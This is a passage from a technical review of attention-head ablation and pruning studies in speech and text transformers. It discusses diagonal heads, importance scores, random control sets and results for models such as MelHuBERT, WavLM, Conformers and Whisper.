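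As a stricter check, Kadir and Sonntag assembled sets of heads that should cause general damage, including whole layers and random sets of up to 400 heads. These scored at most 0.025 on their measure, compared with about 0.125 for the best selected set. In a speech encoder, the heads with the largest outputs could serve the same purpose. It is also useful to compare sounds within the phoneme task. Ablating heads that supply evidence from neighbouring frames should impair classification more for stop closures than for the middle of long vowels.

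### A checklist for reporting

A report of a phoneme ablation should give:

- the accuracy of the intact model, of the model with all heads off and of always guessing the most common class, for each language;
- every loss in points and as a share of the range, with the numbers behind any curve;
- the origin of the labels, their boundary error if known, the share of silent frames and the accuracy on clean frames;
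- accuracy for each phoneme, the main confusions before and after the ablation, and the average log-probability;
- where in the layer the heads were switched off, what replaced their output and whether the readout was frozen or retrained;
- the grouping rule, the recordings used for it, and the number of heads removed from each layer;
- the number of random and layer-matched control sets, their full spread and the rank of the tested set among them;
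- which speakers served for training, selection and scoring;
- an interval from resampling utterances or speakers, and separate results for every encoder trained;
- the loss on a second task for the tested heads and for the controls.

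## Why a successful pruning does not show which heads were used

Pruning removes heads to make a model smaller or faster, and it succeeds if the smaller model scores about as well as the original. Both phoneme studies drew lessons for pruning from their ablations, but the reverse inference fails, because the heads left after a successful pruning aren't necessarily the ones the original model used. A successful pruning shows that a smaller set of heads can be enough, and one model may contain many such sets. If two heads carry the same cue, a pruning method can remove either one without harm, and which one it removes may depend on chance. Many pruning studies also keep training the model as they remove heads, so the model they test at the end differs from the original in more than the missing heads.

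### The studies of 2019

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from two trained text models without further training. One translated English into French, and the other was a version of BERT that predicted whether one sentence follows from another. They multiplied each head's output by a mask $\xi_h$, which is 1 for an active head and 0 for a removed one.

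The first experiment removed the 96 self-attention heads in the translation model's encoder one at a time. Only eight of the removals had a statistically significant effect on BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches human ones. Four of those eight improved the score. The largest drop was 0.53 points, from the full model's 36.05.

Michel and colleagues then removed all but the best head in a layer. This did little harm in most layers, but in the last layer where the translation model's decoder attends to its encoder, it lowered the score by 13.56 points. Finally, they ranked all the heads by an importance score and removed them, starting with the least important. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's with no noticeable loss. Performance dropped sharply when they removed more.

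Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, let the model itself learn which heads to drop. They started from a trained English–Russian translation model with 48 encoder heads and gave each head a gate $g_h$ that multiplies its output. They then continued training with the objective

$$L=L_{\text{translation}}+\lambda\sum_{h}\big(1-P(g_h=0)\big)$$

The sum is the expected number of heads whose gates are not closed, so a larger $\lambda$ leads to a smaller model. The gates vary at random during training but end up almost fully open or almost fully closed. The researchers kept the decoder fixed so that it could not take over the functions of pruned encoder heads.

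Ten encoder heads were enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full model. On film subtitles, which are easier to translate, four were enough to stay within 0.25. Before pruning, Voita and colleagues had identified heads with recognisable roles. "Positional" heads, the closest equivalent of diagonal heads in speech, give their largest weight to the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice, this is the previous or next word. Other heads follow grammatical relations or attend to the rarest words. A model pruned to 17 heads still had heads for all these roles. Because the specialised heads were the last to be pruned, Voita and colleagues concluded that they matter most.

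Kovaleva and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, found that disabling some heads in fine-tuned BERT models improved performance. Their results on specialised heads seem to conflict with Voita's. In most of their tasks, the head in each layer whose removal did the most damage did not tend to have an interpretable attention pattern.

### When the remaining heads can adapt

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, suggest that the two results conflict because the studies measured different things. Kovaleva and colleagues kept the other heads fixed, while Voita and colleagues let them adapt. Let $\theta$ be the trained weights and $S(\theta,H)$ the model's score with those weights and all heads active. The two kinds of importance can then be written as

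$$\Delta_{\text{fixed}}(h)=S(\theta,H)-S(\theta,H\setminus h)$$

$$\Delta_{\text{adapted}}(h)=S(\theta,H)-\max_{\theta'}S(\theta',H\setminus h)$$

Here $\theta'$ stands for the adapted weights. As with a retrained readout, the second quantity should be no larger than the first, but it can be much smaller. Suppose a diagonal head A adds 3 to the margin of the correct phoneme over its strongest competitor, and a global head B adds nothing:

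| Stage | From A | From B | From the rest | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3 | 0 | −1 | 2 | Correct |
| A removed | – | 0 | −1 | −1 | Wrong |
| A removed, training continued | – | 2.5 | −1 | 1.5 | Correct |

The importance of A, measured by the margin, is 3 when the other weights are fixed and 0.5 after they adapt. The pruned model works well without A, and B is now essential. But the original model relied on A for this frame, and B contributed nothing.

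Voita and colleagues saw this kind of change in their model. As they pruned more heads, some roles "drifted" to other heads, and positional heads began to follow grammatical relations as well. *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads* (Budhraja, Pande and colleagues, 2020) found that the remaining heads compensate roughly equally for the pruned ones during fine-tuning. Pruning one head may therefore change many others slightly, with no single head obviously replacing it.

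Wen and colleagues see advantages in both measures. They consider adaptation more realistic because training does not normally prepare a model to lose a single head, and because several heads may carry out one operation together. But if the heads change too much, they no longer correspond one to one with the original heads, so their roles don't show what the original heads did. A claim about which heads a trained model relies on for phonemes is about its fixed weights, so the evidence has to come from a model whose remaining heads did not adapt.

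Pruning a trained model also leaves open whether the removed heads were useful during training. Voita and colleagues trained new models from scratch with the same number of heads in each layer as their pruned ones. The smallest pruned model scored 28.90 BLEU, compared with 28.41 for its counterpart trained from scratch and 29.6 for the full model. In *Losing Heads in the Lottery* (2020), Behnke and Heafield removed up to three quarters of a translation model's heads early in training, with an average loss of 0.1 BLEU for Turkish to English. Removing heads before training gives lower quality. Extra heads can thus help a model learn even if it can later do without them.

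### A gradient is not a deletion

With hundreds of heads, testing every removal takes many runs. Michel and colleagues therefore ranked heads by a gradient score, which they could calculate for all heads at once:

$$I_h=\mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

Here $L(x)$ is the loss on example $x$, and the derivative is taken with the head fully on, at $\xi_h=1$. It measures how fast the loss changes as the mask moves slightly away from 1. Removing the head moves the mask to 0, so the score predicts the result well only if the loss changes at a steady rate between 1 and 0.

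It often doesn't. Take a readout that chooses between two phonemes, with a margin $m$ in favour of the correct one. Its loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, which is almost flat when $m$ is large. Suppose head A adds 8 to the margin of one frame and head B adds 0.5 to the margin of another:

| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin with the head | 6 | 1 |
| Margin without it | −2 | 0.5 |
| Gradient score | 0.020 | 0.134 |
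| Actual rise in loss | 2.12 | 0.16 |
| Label after removal | Wrong | Correct |

For head A, the gradient score is 8 × 1/(1 + e⁶), or 0.020. The score is low because the readout already gives the correct label a probability near 1, so a small reduction in A's output hardly changes the loss. B's score is almost seven times as high. Pruning by this score would remove A first, even though removing A raises the loss 13 times as much as removing B and is the only removal that changes a label.

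One remedy is to add up the gradients at many points between 0 and 1 instead of using only the gradient at 1. The score in *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) does this for attention weights. For pruning BERT, it worked only about as well as the simpler gradient score, so errors like the one in the example may not have been the main problem there.

Michel and colleagues used an absolute value in $I_h$ so that positive and negative effects on different examples would not cancel out, but it also gives a head that strongly harms the model as high a score as one that strongly helps it. Pruning by this score therefore keeps both, so a head that survives was not necessarily useful.

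Michel and colleagues also ranked heads by measuring the effect of each deletion directly, but the gradient score gave a better pruning order. Neither ranking accounts for how heads interact once several are removed. Mishra found an extreme case of interaction among neurons in feed-forward layers. In all 50 groups of 100 neurons, the effects of removing single neurons added up to a predicted fall in the loss, but removing the whole group raised the loss in 90% of the groups. Heads are much larger than neurons and their effects are easier to measure, but a good pruning order still does not reliably show what each head did.

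### Ranked and random pruning

If a ranking identifies the heads that matter, pruning by it should preserve accuracy better than removing the same number at random. Budhraja and colleagues tested this in translation models and BERT. They found that a large fraction of heads could be removed at random with limited effect on accuracy, and concluded that interpreting what heads do "does not strongly inform pruning".

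Other results show a clear advantage for ranking. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) looked for heads in GPT-2-XL that were redundant for predicting Wikipedia text. Removing 471 of the model's 1,200 heads at random, as a control, raised perplexity (a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word) from 10.08 to 146.82. In a second version of the experiment, which tested prediction of the last word of a passage, random pruning cut accuracy from 61% to 20%.

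The amount of pruning explains part of the disagreement. Bouchaffra ranked the heads of GPT-2 by a score based on Shapley values in *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026). With up to about 12% of heads removed, random pruning occasionally gave a lower perplexity than pruning by the ranking. Beyond that, pruning by the ranking consistently gave better results, and randomly pruning 20% of heads raised perplexity by about a third. When a model has many heads to spare, most random choices are harmless, so successful pruning by a ranking is weak evidence for the ranking.

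Further training can also reduce the difference, because the remaining heads can make up for a poor choice of which heads to remove. Budhraja and colleagues fine-tuned their pruned models. Mishra did not, and the ranking greatly affected his results. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model kept about half its accuracy on school mathematics after he removed the 40 heads that were least important for its reasoning text. When he chose the 40 heads by the size of their weights instead, accuracy fell to 1.2%.

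A pruning study needs random control sets as much as an ablation study does, and the model should get the same further training whichever set is removed. If the model is more accurate after losing the ranked set than after losing random sets, the ranking contains some information about which heads the model can do without. The comparison tests the set as a whole, so it doesn't show that each head in it was unused.

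### Other tasks, other abilities and other training runs

Pruning methods usually keep one overall score close to its original value, so a pruned model can lose an ability that rarely affects that score. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* found that removing heads that were redundant for ordinary prediction made the models reproduce fewer passages from their training data word for word. This loss may be welcome, but it shows that the "redundant" heads had been doing something the pruning criterion did not measure.

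Pruning criteria often allow some loss of performance. In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020), Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky masked parts of BERT as long as it kept at least 90% of its full performance. For a speech model that labels 72% of frames correctly, the same rule would accept a pruned model that labels 64.8% correctly. The pruned model could mislabel every frame of a class that makes up 5% of speech and still meet the criterion.

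How many heads a model can spare also depends on the task. With the same type of BERT model and no retraining, Michel and colleagues could remove up to 60% of the heads for judging whether a film review is positive, about 50% for judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and 40% for judging whether one sentence follows from another. In Mishra's four models, removing 12% to 15% of heads, starting with the least important, was enough to halve accuracy on mathematics.

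The lists of important heads are more alike when the tasks are similar. When Michel and colleagues again removed one head at a time, but on a different kind of text, the effects correlated with the original ones at above 0.5. *Self-Attention Attribution* reports strong correlations between datasets for similar tasks. But in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, the redundant heads differed between the two prediction tests and between models.

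Even for a single task, the ranking of heads can change between training runs. *Picking the Underused Heads* (2023) trained BART-large, a text model, to summarise dialogues with several random seeds and learning rates. Some heads scored consistently high or low, but the overall pattern of importance scores differed between runs. The ranking can also depend on the examples used for scoring. For one of Mishra's larger models, ranking by reasoning text did 22.8 points better than ranking by final answers with one sample of examples, but 7.2 and 18.8 points worse with two others.

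Wen and colleagues trained small transformers on a much simpler task, closing brackets in correctly nested sequences such as "[()]". All of the models reached at least 97% accuracy, but their attention maps differed widely between training runs. Across 40 random starting points, the sum of squared differences between two maps averaged 2.20, not far below the 2.85 the researchers calculated for purely random maps. Models can thus solve the same task equally well with very different attention, so a list of surviving heads from one run may not apply to the next.

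### Pruning a speech encoder

The pruning results discussed so far all concern text. In *Compressing Transformer-Based Self-Supervised Models for Speech Processing*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2022) pruned MelHuBERT, a speech encoder with 12 layers and 144 heads. They trained it on 960 hours of LibriSpeech by sorting all frames into 512 clusters of similar sounds, hiding parts of each recording and having the model predict each hidden frame's cluster.

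In each round of pruning, they calculated a gradient score for every head on a quarter of the training data, rescaled the scores within each layer and removed the lowest-scoring heads. They trained the remaining model for 25,000 steps before the next round. The scores came from the cluster-prediction task, so phone labels did not affect which heads were removed.

The researchers tested the pruned encoders by training new readouts for phone recognition and speaker identification. Phone recognition requires only the sequence of phones in an utterance, not a label for every frame. The readout could also combine the outputs of all 12 layers, so it depended less on the last layer than the readouts in the two phoneme studies did.

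MelHuBERT kept its performance on both tasks with only a third of its heads, and after light pruning it did better than the original. This resembles Yang and colleagues' finding that a speech model can lose more than half its heads, but the MelHuBERT heads had 25,000 steps to adapt after every round of pruning, and the readouts were new as well. The result is therefore a case of $\Delta_{\text{adapted}}$ for a whole set of heads, and it doesn't show how much the intact encoder relied on the 96 heads it lost.

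Lin and colleagues also tracked the heads' diagonality with Zhang and colleagues' measure, which is 1 for a perfect diagonal. The average was about 0.64 in the intact model and rose as pruning went on. Lin and colleagues call 0.64 high, but a uniform attention map over a long recording scores about 0.56, so many of the heads may be only weakly diagonal.

They attribute the rise to the training between rounds, in which less diagonal heads became more diagonal, and conclude that diagonal heads are significant. Selection could also contribute. If three heads score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the average is 0.63, and removing the last one raises it to 0.70 without changing any head. Comparing each surviving head's score before and after the 25,000 steps would separate the two effects. If training is the main cause, the surviving heads took on more local attention because predicting clusters required it,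 and the diagonal heads in the pruned model were partly a product of pruning.

### Replacing diagonal heads with fixed operations

A perfectly diagonal head attends only to its own frame, so calculating its attention map is wasted work. Lin and colleagues tested whether highly diagonal heads could do without learned attention. In one experiment, they replaced the maps of the most diagonal heads with identity maps, round by round. In another, they replaced these heads with one-dimensional convolutions, which in their general form compute

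$$y_t=\sum_{k=-10}^{10}W_k\,x_{t+k}$$

The output for frame $t$ is a weighted combination of that frame and the ten frames on either side. The learned weights $W_k$ are the same at every position and in every recording. Of the widths tested, 21 frames worked best. At 10 milliseconds per frame, this covers about a fifth of a second, enough for a typical phoneme and part of its neighbours. The researchers trained the rest of the model further in both experiments.

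| Treatment of the heads | Phone recognition |
|---|---|
| Ordinary pruning by gradient score | As good as the intact model down to a third of the heads |
| Identity maps for highly diagonal heads | About 2% to 3% worse than ordinary pruning |
| Convolutions for highly diagonal heads | On par with ordinary pruning |

Diagonal heads can be both the most important heads and easy to replace, because the phoneme studies and the MelHuBERT experiments removed different things. When Yang and colleagues zeroed a diagonal head, the encoder lost everything the head contributed, including information from nearby frames. A convolution that replaces the head still collects that information and drops only the comparison of queries and keys, which lets a head choose different frames in each recording. The encoder may therefore need information from nearby frames without needing attention to select it.

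The identity map is a more severe change because it cuts off the neighbouring frames. The small drop in performance suggests that many highly diagonal heads took little from those frames, or that the rest of the encoder learned to collect the same evidence. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because training continued after the replacement. Also testing each model immediately after the replacement, before the first of the 25,000 steps, could separate them. That test would show how much the trained system relied on what was removed, and comparing it with the result after training would show how much of the drop the smaller model could not recover.

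Some models do well with attention that never depends on the input. In *Input-independent Attention Weights Are Expressive Enough*, Wu, Hsieh and colleagues (2020) pretrained audio transformers with several kinds of attention and used them to classify phonemes and speakers. The version with input-independent weights performed comparably to ordinary self-attention and took about 20% less time to train and run. Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can generate correct sequences of nested brackets of any length even if every position attends equally to all the positions before it. The models they trained with this fixed attention were more than 99% accurate.

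In these models the attention was fixed during training, so the other weights could adapt to it. Their success shows that a speech encoder can learn useful phoneme representations even when its attention doesn't depend on what the frames contain. An encoder trained with ordinary attention may depend on its diagonal heads, and imposing a fixed pattern on it after training could harm its performance far more.

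## Results from other speech models

The evidence for diagonal heads comes from TERA and Mockingjay, small encoders trained to reconstruct mel spectrograms. Most current speech research uses other models. Wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM process the raw waveform with a stack of convolutions and learn by predicting masked stretches of speech. OpenAI's Whisper is a speech recogniser whose encoder was trained together with a decoder that outputs the transcript.

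A search of preprints found no study that removes heads from any of these encoders and measures phoneme classification. Phoneme research on them usually compares layers. For example, *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (2026) traces when during training, and in which layers, phonemes become decodable in HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. The pruning of MelHuBERT comes closer, but the remaining heads and the readouts adapted after heads were removed. The other experiments found either test part of the diagonal-head claim or remove heads and measure the effect on a different task.

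### How much surrounding sound HuBERT needs

If a model recognises phonemes mainly from nearby frames, it should lose little accuracy when distant sound is removed. Meng, Goldwater and Tang (2025) tested this in *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models*, using the 12-layer base version of HuBERT. They trained a linear phone readout on each layer, using recordings of read newspaper text. Then they cut the audio to a window around one frame, ran the encoder on it alone and used the same readout to classify that frame. Once the window reached 2 seconds, the error rate in every layer was close to the rate for the whole utterance.

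They also simulated live use, in which the model has only a little of the sound that follows each frame. The readout on layer 9 was again the one trained on full utterances:

| Audio available to HuBERT | Phone error rate |
|---|---|
| Whole utterance | 11.9% |
| All earlier audio and 400 milliseconds of later audio | 12.5% |
| 2 seconds of earlier audio and 400 milliseconds of later audio | 13.7% |

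A second method left the audio intact and calculated how much a small change in each input frame would alter a layer's output. This influence fell steeply with distance. In HuBERT's higher layers, the influence was about as concentrated as in a six-layer transformer that Meng and colleagues had trained directly on phone labels. Layers that drew more on the surrounding frames generally had lower phone error, except for the last two layers of wav2vec 2.0.

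Shortening the input gives better evidence about distance than the span limit of the 2020 study, because the results are numerical and the input is still ordinary speech. This supports the part of the claim about nearby sound. But a 2-second window reaches 1 second to each side, or about 11 phones at roughly 90 milliseconds each, which is far more than a sharp diagonal head covers. A global head also has access to everything in the window, so the experiment cannot show which kind of head collects the evidence.

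Two other papers report evidence of local attention in larger models. *Towards Building ASR Systems for the Next Billion Users* (2021) added up the attention between phonemes in a speech recogniser fine-tuned for Hindi. A large share of its heads attended to the next phoneme, the previous one or the nearest silence. Nobody removed those heads, so the result shows where they attend but not whether the model uses them to classify phonemes.

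*Interpreting A Pre-trained Model Is A Key For Model Architecture Optimization* (2021) reports that in some layers of wav2vec 2.0, certain frames receive strong attention from every position, a vertical pattern. Restricting some layers to local attention improved speech recognition by up to 4.8 percentage points. This fits Yang and colleagues' suspicion that vertical attention can obscure phonemes. However, the gain comes from comparing two architectures after training for recognition, during which the other weights could adapt to the restriction.

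### Attention to similar sounds in a Conformer

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Shim and colleagues, who studied a Conformer with 16 layers of four heads each, trained on 960 hours of LibriSpeech to transcribe speech. They measured diagonality with a rescaled version of Yang and colleagues' score and found that only the upper eight layers were strongly diagonal. In the lower eight, frames attended to similar sounds anywhere in the utterance, such as [s] to [z] or the vowel of "see" to that of "sit", which they call "phonetic localization".

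They compared the attention between each pair of phonemes with the share that even attention would give, much as Yang and colleagues did in their phoneme relation maps. The main difference is that, when measuring attention within one phoneme, they left out frames from the same uninterrupted stretch. Otherwise, a diagonal head, which attends mostly to neighbouring frames, would appear to favour its own phoneme merely because those frames usually share a label. The maps in the two ablation studies lack this correction, so Gopinath and Rodriguez may have been seeing ordinary diagonal attention when they found that phonemes drew mainly on frames of the same phoneme.

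With the correction, the Conformer's phonemes still attended strongly to other occurrences of themselves. In the lower layers, sounds made in similar ways also attended strongly to one another, including [b] and [p], [g] and [k], and the nasal consonants.

Shim and colleagues then trained a separate linear readout on each layer's output to classify 36 phonemes and silence. Accuracy rose from 53.8% before the first attention layer to 81.7% at layer 8. It declined in the upper layers, which they attribute to the conversion of phonetic information into text. Accuracy rose in the layers with little diagonal attention and fell in those with the most, the reverse of what one would expect from the diagonal-head claim.

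These figures are for whole layers, though, and each Conformer layer contains feed-forward networks and a convolution as well as attention. Any of these could have produced the improvement. The convolution covers 31 frames of 40 milliseconds, or about 1.2 seconds, so it can collect the local evidence that TERA can obtain only through its heads. The 53.8% is also based on 85 milliseconds of audio, compared with 25 for TERA without attention, because two convolutions before the first layer combine seven of the original frames.

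Shim and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, arguing that the convolution is too short to gather long-range information, so only attention could produce the phonetic patterns they observed. This is a good argument about what the maps show, since a convolution cannot select frames by their content, but it doesn't establish that attention to distant [s] frames helps the model classify an [s]. Stacked convolutions also reach further than a single one. If each layer covers 15 frames on either side, information can travel 4.8 seconds in eight layers.

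In the main paper, the researchers did not remove heads from the trained model. In the closest experiments, they trained new models in which several consecutive layers share one set of attention maps. With 12 different maps in total, the word error rate on the harder LibriSpeech test set was 8.6% when the lower eight layers shared their maps and 8.2% when the upper eight did, compared with 8.4% for the ordinary model. The lower layers therefore seem to benefit more from varied attention. But the score counts errors in words rather than phonemes, and these models were trained with shared maps rather than altered after training.

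### Removing part of a head's attention score

Shim and Sung, two of the same researchers, did intervene in a trained model in their follow-up, *Similarity and Content-based Phonetic Self Attention for Speech Recognition* (2022). They split the attention score into two terms. The similarity term compares the attending frame with the attended one. The content term depends only on the attended frame, so it draws all positions towards the same sounds, as a vertical head does.

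They used this modified attention in the lower six layers of a Conformer and trained the model for recognition. Then they fixed the weights and discarded one term at a time:

| Terms kept in the lower six layers | Word error rate, harder test set |
|---|---|
| Both | 7.93% |
| Similarity only | 8.54% |
| Content only | 9.35% |

The model relies more on comparing frames than on the tendency of certain sounds to draw attention from every frame, but it needs both for its best score. Without the similarity term, every frame has the same attention map, so the heads still pass information between frames but cannot adapt it to the receiving frame. The loss was only 1.42 points, which may mean that the rest of the network does most of what recognition requires.

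Shim and Sung also left all position information out of the modified attention, so its heads cannot simply attend "two frames back", although the convolutions may give them indirect clues to position. The model still did slightly better than the ordinary Conformer, which had a word error rate of 8.21%. This suggests that a recogniser with convolutions can learn to work without explicitly positional heads in its lower layers. It does not show whether a trained encoder without such convolutions could do without its diagonal heads.

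### Single heads in WavLM and wav2vec 2.0

Among studies of widely used encoders, the closest match to the phoneme experiments is *A Head-Level Investigative Study of Self-Supervised Backbones for Synthetic Speech Detection*, by Mallat, Panariello and colleagues (2026). They used the base versions of WavLM and wav2vec 2.0, each with 12 layers of 12 heads, to tell genuine recordings from "spoofed" ones produced by speech synthesis or voice conversion. They kept the encoders fixed, averaged a layer's output over all frames, and passed the average to a linear classifier.

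The researchers first trained a readout on every layer and chose the best layer, which was layer 7 in WavLM and layer 5 in wav2vec 2.0. They then removed one head at a time from that layer by zeroing the head's block of the output projection, and kept the readout frozen. They measured performance by the equal error rate (lower is better), which is the error rate at the threshold where the system accepts fake recordings as often as it rejects genuine ones.

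In WavLM, removing any of three heads raised the error by 1.2 to 1.5 percentage points, and most of the others had little effect. Removing some heads lowered the error. Mallat and colleagues call these "interfering" heads, and tested them jointly by keeping only the highest-ranked heads of the layer:

| Encoder | Heads kept | Error, all heads | Error, reduced set | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
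| WavLM | 9 of 12 | 5.66% | 4.92% | 13% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 8 of 12 | 6.85% | 5.31% | 22% |

The researchers ranked the heads on one set of recordings and measured the final error on another, so choosing heads to suit the test recordings does not explain the gain. They report no confidence intervals and no results for ablating random sets of heads. The paper gives two error rates for each intact model, 5.4% and 5.66% for WavLM and 6.4% and 6.85% for wav2vec 2.0, probably because the samples differ. The reductions in error from ablation are about three times as large as those differences.

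The heads' roles also held for newer kinds of fake speech. On a second set of 16 synthesis methods, removing the two most important WavLM heads raised the error by 2.1 to 2.6 points. On the methods used to train the readout, the error stayed near zero whichever head was removed, so testing only on those methods would have made every head seem dispensable.

Mallat and colleagues trained classifiers on the output of each WavLM head to identify which of eight methods had produced a fake recording. Accuracy was between 76% and 82% for every head, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Yet removing heads from the complete detector showed that they ranged from essential to harmful. If phoneme information is spread as evenly, decoding from single heads would provide little evidence about which heads a phoneme classifier relies on.

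Interfering heads in two common encoders make it more plausible that some vertical or global heads lower phoneme accuracy too. But Mallat and colleagues did not sort the heads by shape, and their readout is poorly suited to finding out whether diagonal heads matter. Averaging a head's output over the frames gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{q=1}^{T}O_h[q]=\sum_{k=1}^{T}\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{q=1}^{T}A_h[q,k]\right)V_h[k]$$

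The bracketed term is the average attention that frame $k$ receives. It equals $1/T$ for both an identity map and a uniform map, so a perfectly diagonal head and a perfectly global head with the same values have the same average output. In the earlier three-frame example, with values 1, 2 and 3, both averages are 2. The final average can still differ somewhat between the two heads, because layer normalisation and the feed-forward network act on each frame before the averaging. A phoneme readout depends far more on the difference between the heads because it classifies each frame separately.

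### Heads in Whisper's decoder

Other studies have removed heads from the parts of speech systems that produce text. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that make Whisper-large-v3 hallucinate by transcribing words when there is no speech. The intact model produced text for 99.97% of 8,732 short recordings of city noise.

The paper masked the decoder's 20 self-attention "heads" one at a time. Each "head" appears to be the set of heads with the same number in all 32 layers, because the later training adjusted the selected heads "of each decoder layer". If so, the three to which the paper attributes over 75% of the hallucinations are 96 of the decoder's 640 self-attention heads. Heads with the same number in different layers need not do similar things.

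| Head numbers masked | Recordings with hallucinated text | Word error rate, clean speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97% | 2.12% |
| 1 and 6 | 50.16% | 5.70% |
| 1 and 11 | 70.03% | 3.80% |
| 6 and 11 | 57.08% | 2.37% |
| 1, 6 and 11 | 24.10% | 3.57% |
| 0, 1, 6 and 11 | 28.91% | 15.87% |

The effects of masking are not additive. Masking head number 0 alone reduced hallucination, but masking it with the other three increased hallucination and greatly harmed recognition. Wang and colleagues also report that masking any of 12 head numbers made hallucination more frequent. Those increases mean little, because the intact model already hallucinated on 99.97% of recordings and the count could rise by at most three. The study did not mask random sets of three head numbers for comparison.

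The researchers then trained the three heads further on noise paired with empty transcripts, rather than leaving them masked. The hallucination rate fell to 15.51%, and the word error rate was 2.19%, almost as low as before. The heads therefore contributed to recognition as well as to hallucination.

*Beyond Transcription* (2025) examined a different fault, in which Whisper repeats itself, and found that it involves different heads. Intervening on a single cross-attention head, which draws on the encoder's output, stopped 78.1% of the repetitions. Changing the decoder's self-attention had no measurable effect.

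### Induction heads in speech and language models

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to what followed it, which lets a model continue a repeated sequence. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) studied such heads in SpiritLM, a 7-billion-parameter language model that processes text and speech as one sequence of tokens. The task was to read a sentence aloud, given one or more examples of a text with its spoken version.

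Pouw and colleagues zeroed the 50 heads with the highest induction scores on speech tokens, which made the results much worse. Zeroing 50 random heads did little harm, and zeroing 50 heads that attended to other earlier tokens slightly improved the results. The effect sizes appear only in a chart. They describe only one random selection, so the spread among random sets is unknown, and that selection was not matched by layer.

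*Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (Fedorchenko and Alumäe, 2026) used better controls. SLAM-ASR connects a fixed speech encoder to a fixed text model through a small trained network. The researchers blocked selected heads of the text model from attending to the speech, which shifts those heads' attention to the rest of the input. They compared blocking ten induction heads with blocking each of ten random sets of ten heads from the same layers, and repeated the test on systems trained with three seeds.

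They also examined pairs of heads in the same layer that read the same speech but have nearly opposite outputs. The main head of each pair was the one whose blocking did the most damage in a separate selection test. The ranges below are word error rates in percent over the three seeds:

| Text model | Intact | Induction heads blocked | Random heads blocked | Main head of pair blocked | Both heads of pair blocked |
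|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 3.3–3.6 | 7.1–8.3 | 3.3–3.6 | 45–56 | 3.8–7.2 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 3.8–4.0 | 23.2–53.5 | 4.0–4.2 | 58–149 | 15–39 |
| Ministral 3-3B | 3.0–3.4 | 3.9–5.5 | 3.1–3.4 | 5.1–13.8 | 3.3–4.2 |

A word error rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors. Ablating the induction heads harms all three models, but by very different amounts. In Gemma the damage also varies widely between seeds, so a single seed would have given a misleading estimate.

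The pairs are relevant to the puzzle in the 2024 phoneme study, where masking the diagonal heads did more harm than masking every head. Fedorchenko and Alumäe measured a balance between paired heads in SLAM-ASR, where the second head subtracts stray attention from the output of the first. If only the first is blocked, the second still subtracts but has nothing to cancel, and recognition collapses. Blocking both avoids most of the damage. A researcher could look for a similar balance in TERA by checking whether the combined output of the diagonal heads points in the opposite direction to that of the other heads.

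### One classifier, two speech problems

The last case is closer to phonetics, but its attention heads are outside the encoder. *Towards Self-Attention Understanding for Automatic Articulatory Processes Analysis* (Baumann, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) studied recordings of 120 children born with a cleft lip or palate. A fixed wav2vec 2.0 encoder fed a classifier that had 16 attention heads of its own and was trained on labels for whole recordings. The labels included nasality (too much air escaping through the nose) and reduced tension, which weakens consonants.

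The researchers pruned each of the 16 heads in turn and measured the change in F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms:

| Head removed | Nasality, change in F1 | Tension, change in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −5.3 points | −11.1 points |
| 13 | −14.0 points | +1.1 points |
| 15 | +3.5 points | −8.5 points |

Head 15 interferes with one decision and supports the other, within the same classifier and on the same words. Its attention weights were fairly low in these recordings, so it would have looked unimportant from the attention maps alone. The scores come from a single turn of three words, and a few changed decisions could shift them by several points. Baumann and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so the larger contrasts are more credible than the small gains.

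### What differs between the models

These results come from systems that differ in several ways at once:

| Model | Training objective | Layers | Convolution | What the intervention tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TERA | Repair spectrograms | 3 | None | Phonemes |
| Mockingjay, large | Repair spectrograms | 12 | None | Phonemes, speakers and reconstruction |
| WavLM and wav2vec 2.0, base | Predict hidden speech | 12 | Before the layers | Fake speech |
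| Shim and Sung's Conformer | Transcribe speech | 16 | Before and inside the layers | Word recognition |
| Whisper's decoder | Transcribe speech | 32 | In the encoder only | Hallucination and repetition |

Convolution probably matters most for the claim about diagonal heads, because it also passes information between nearby frames. In a Conformer, this exchange continues when every head is off, so the all-heads-off baseline should be higher, and removing diagonal heads may reduce accuracy less. Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT have no convolution inside their transformer layers, but they use one before the first layer to supply position information. It spans about 2.5 seconds, so their baseline would not be a single-frame classifier either.

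Both the training objective and the number of training rounds affect which layers hold phoneme information. HuBERT normally trains in rounds, and the second round's targets come from the first round's model. *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0* (2025) reports that after layer 9, the correlation between the model's output and phoneme identity drops sharply in first-round models but not in second-round ones. Ablating heads in the same late layer could therefore give different results for two encoders with the same design and objective.

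Deeper models have more room for self-repair. TERA has 24 heads above its first layer, while base-size WavLM and wav2vec 2.0 each have 132.

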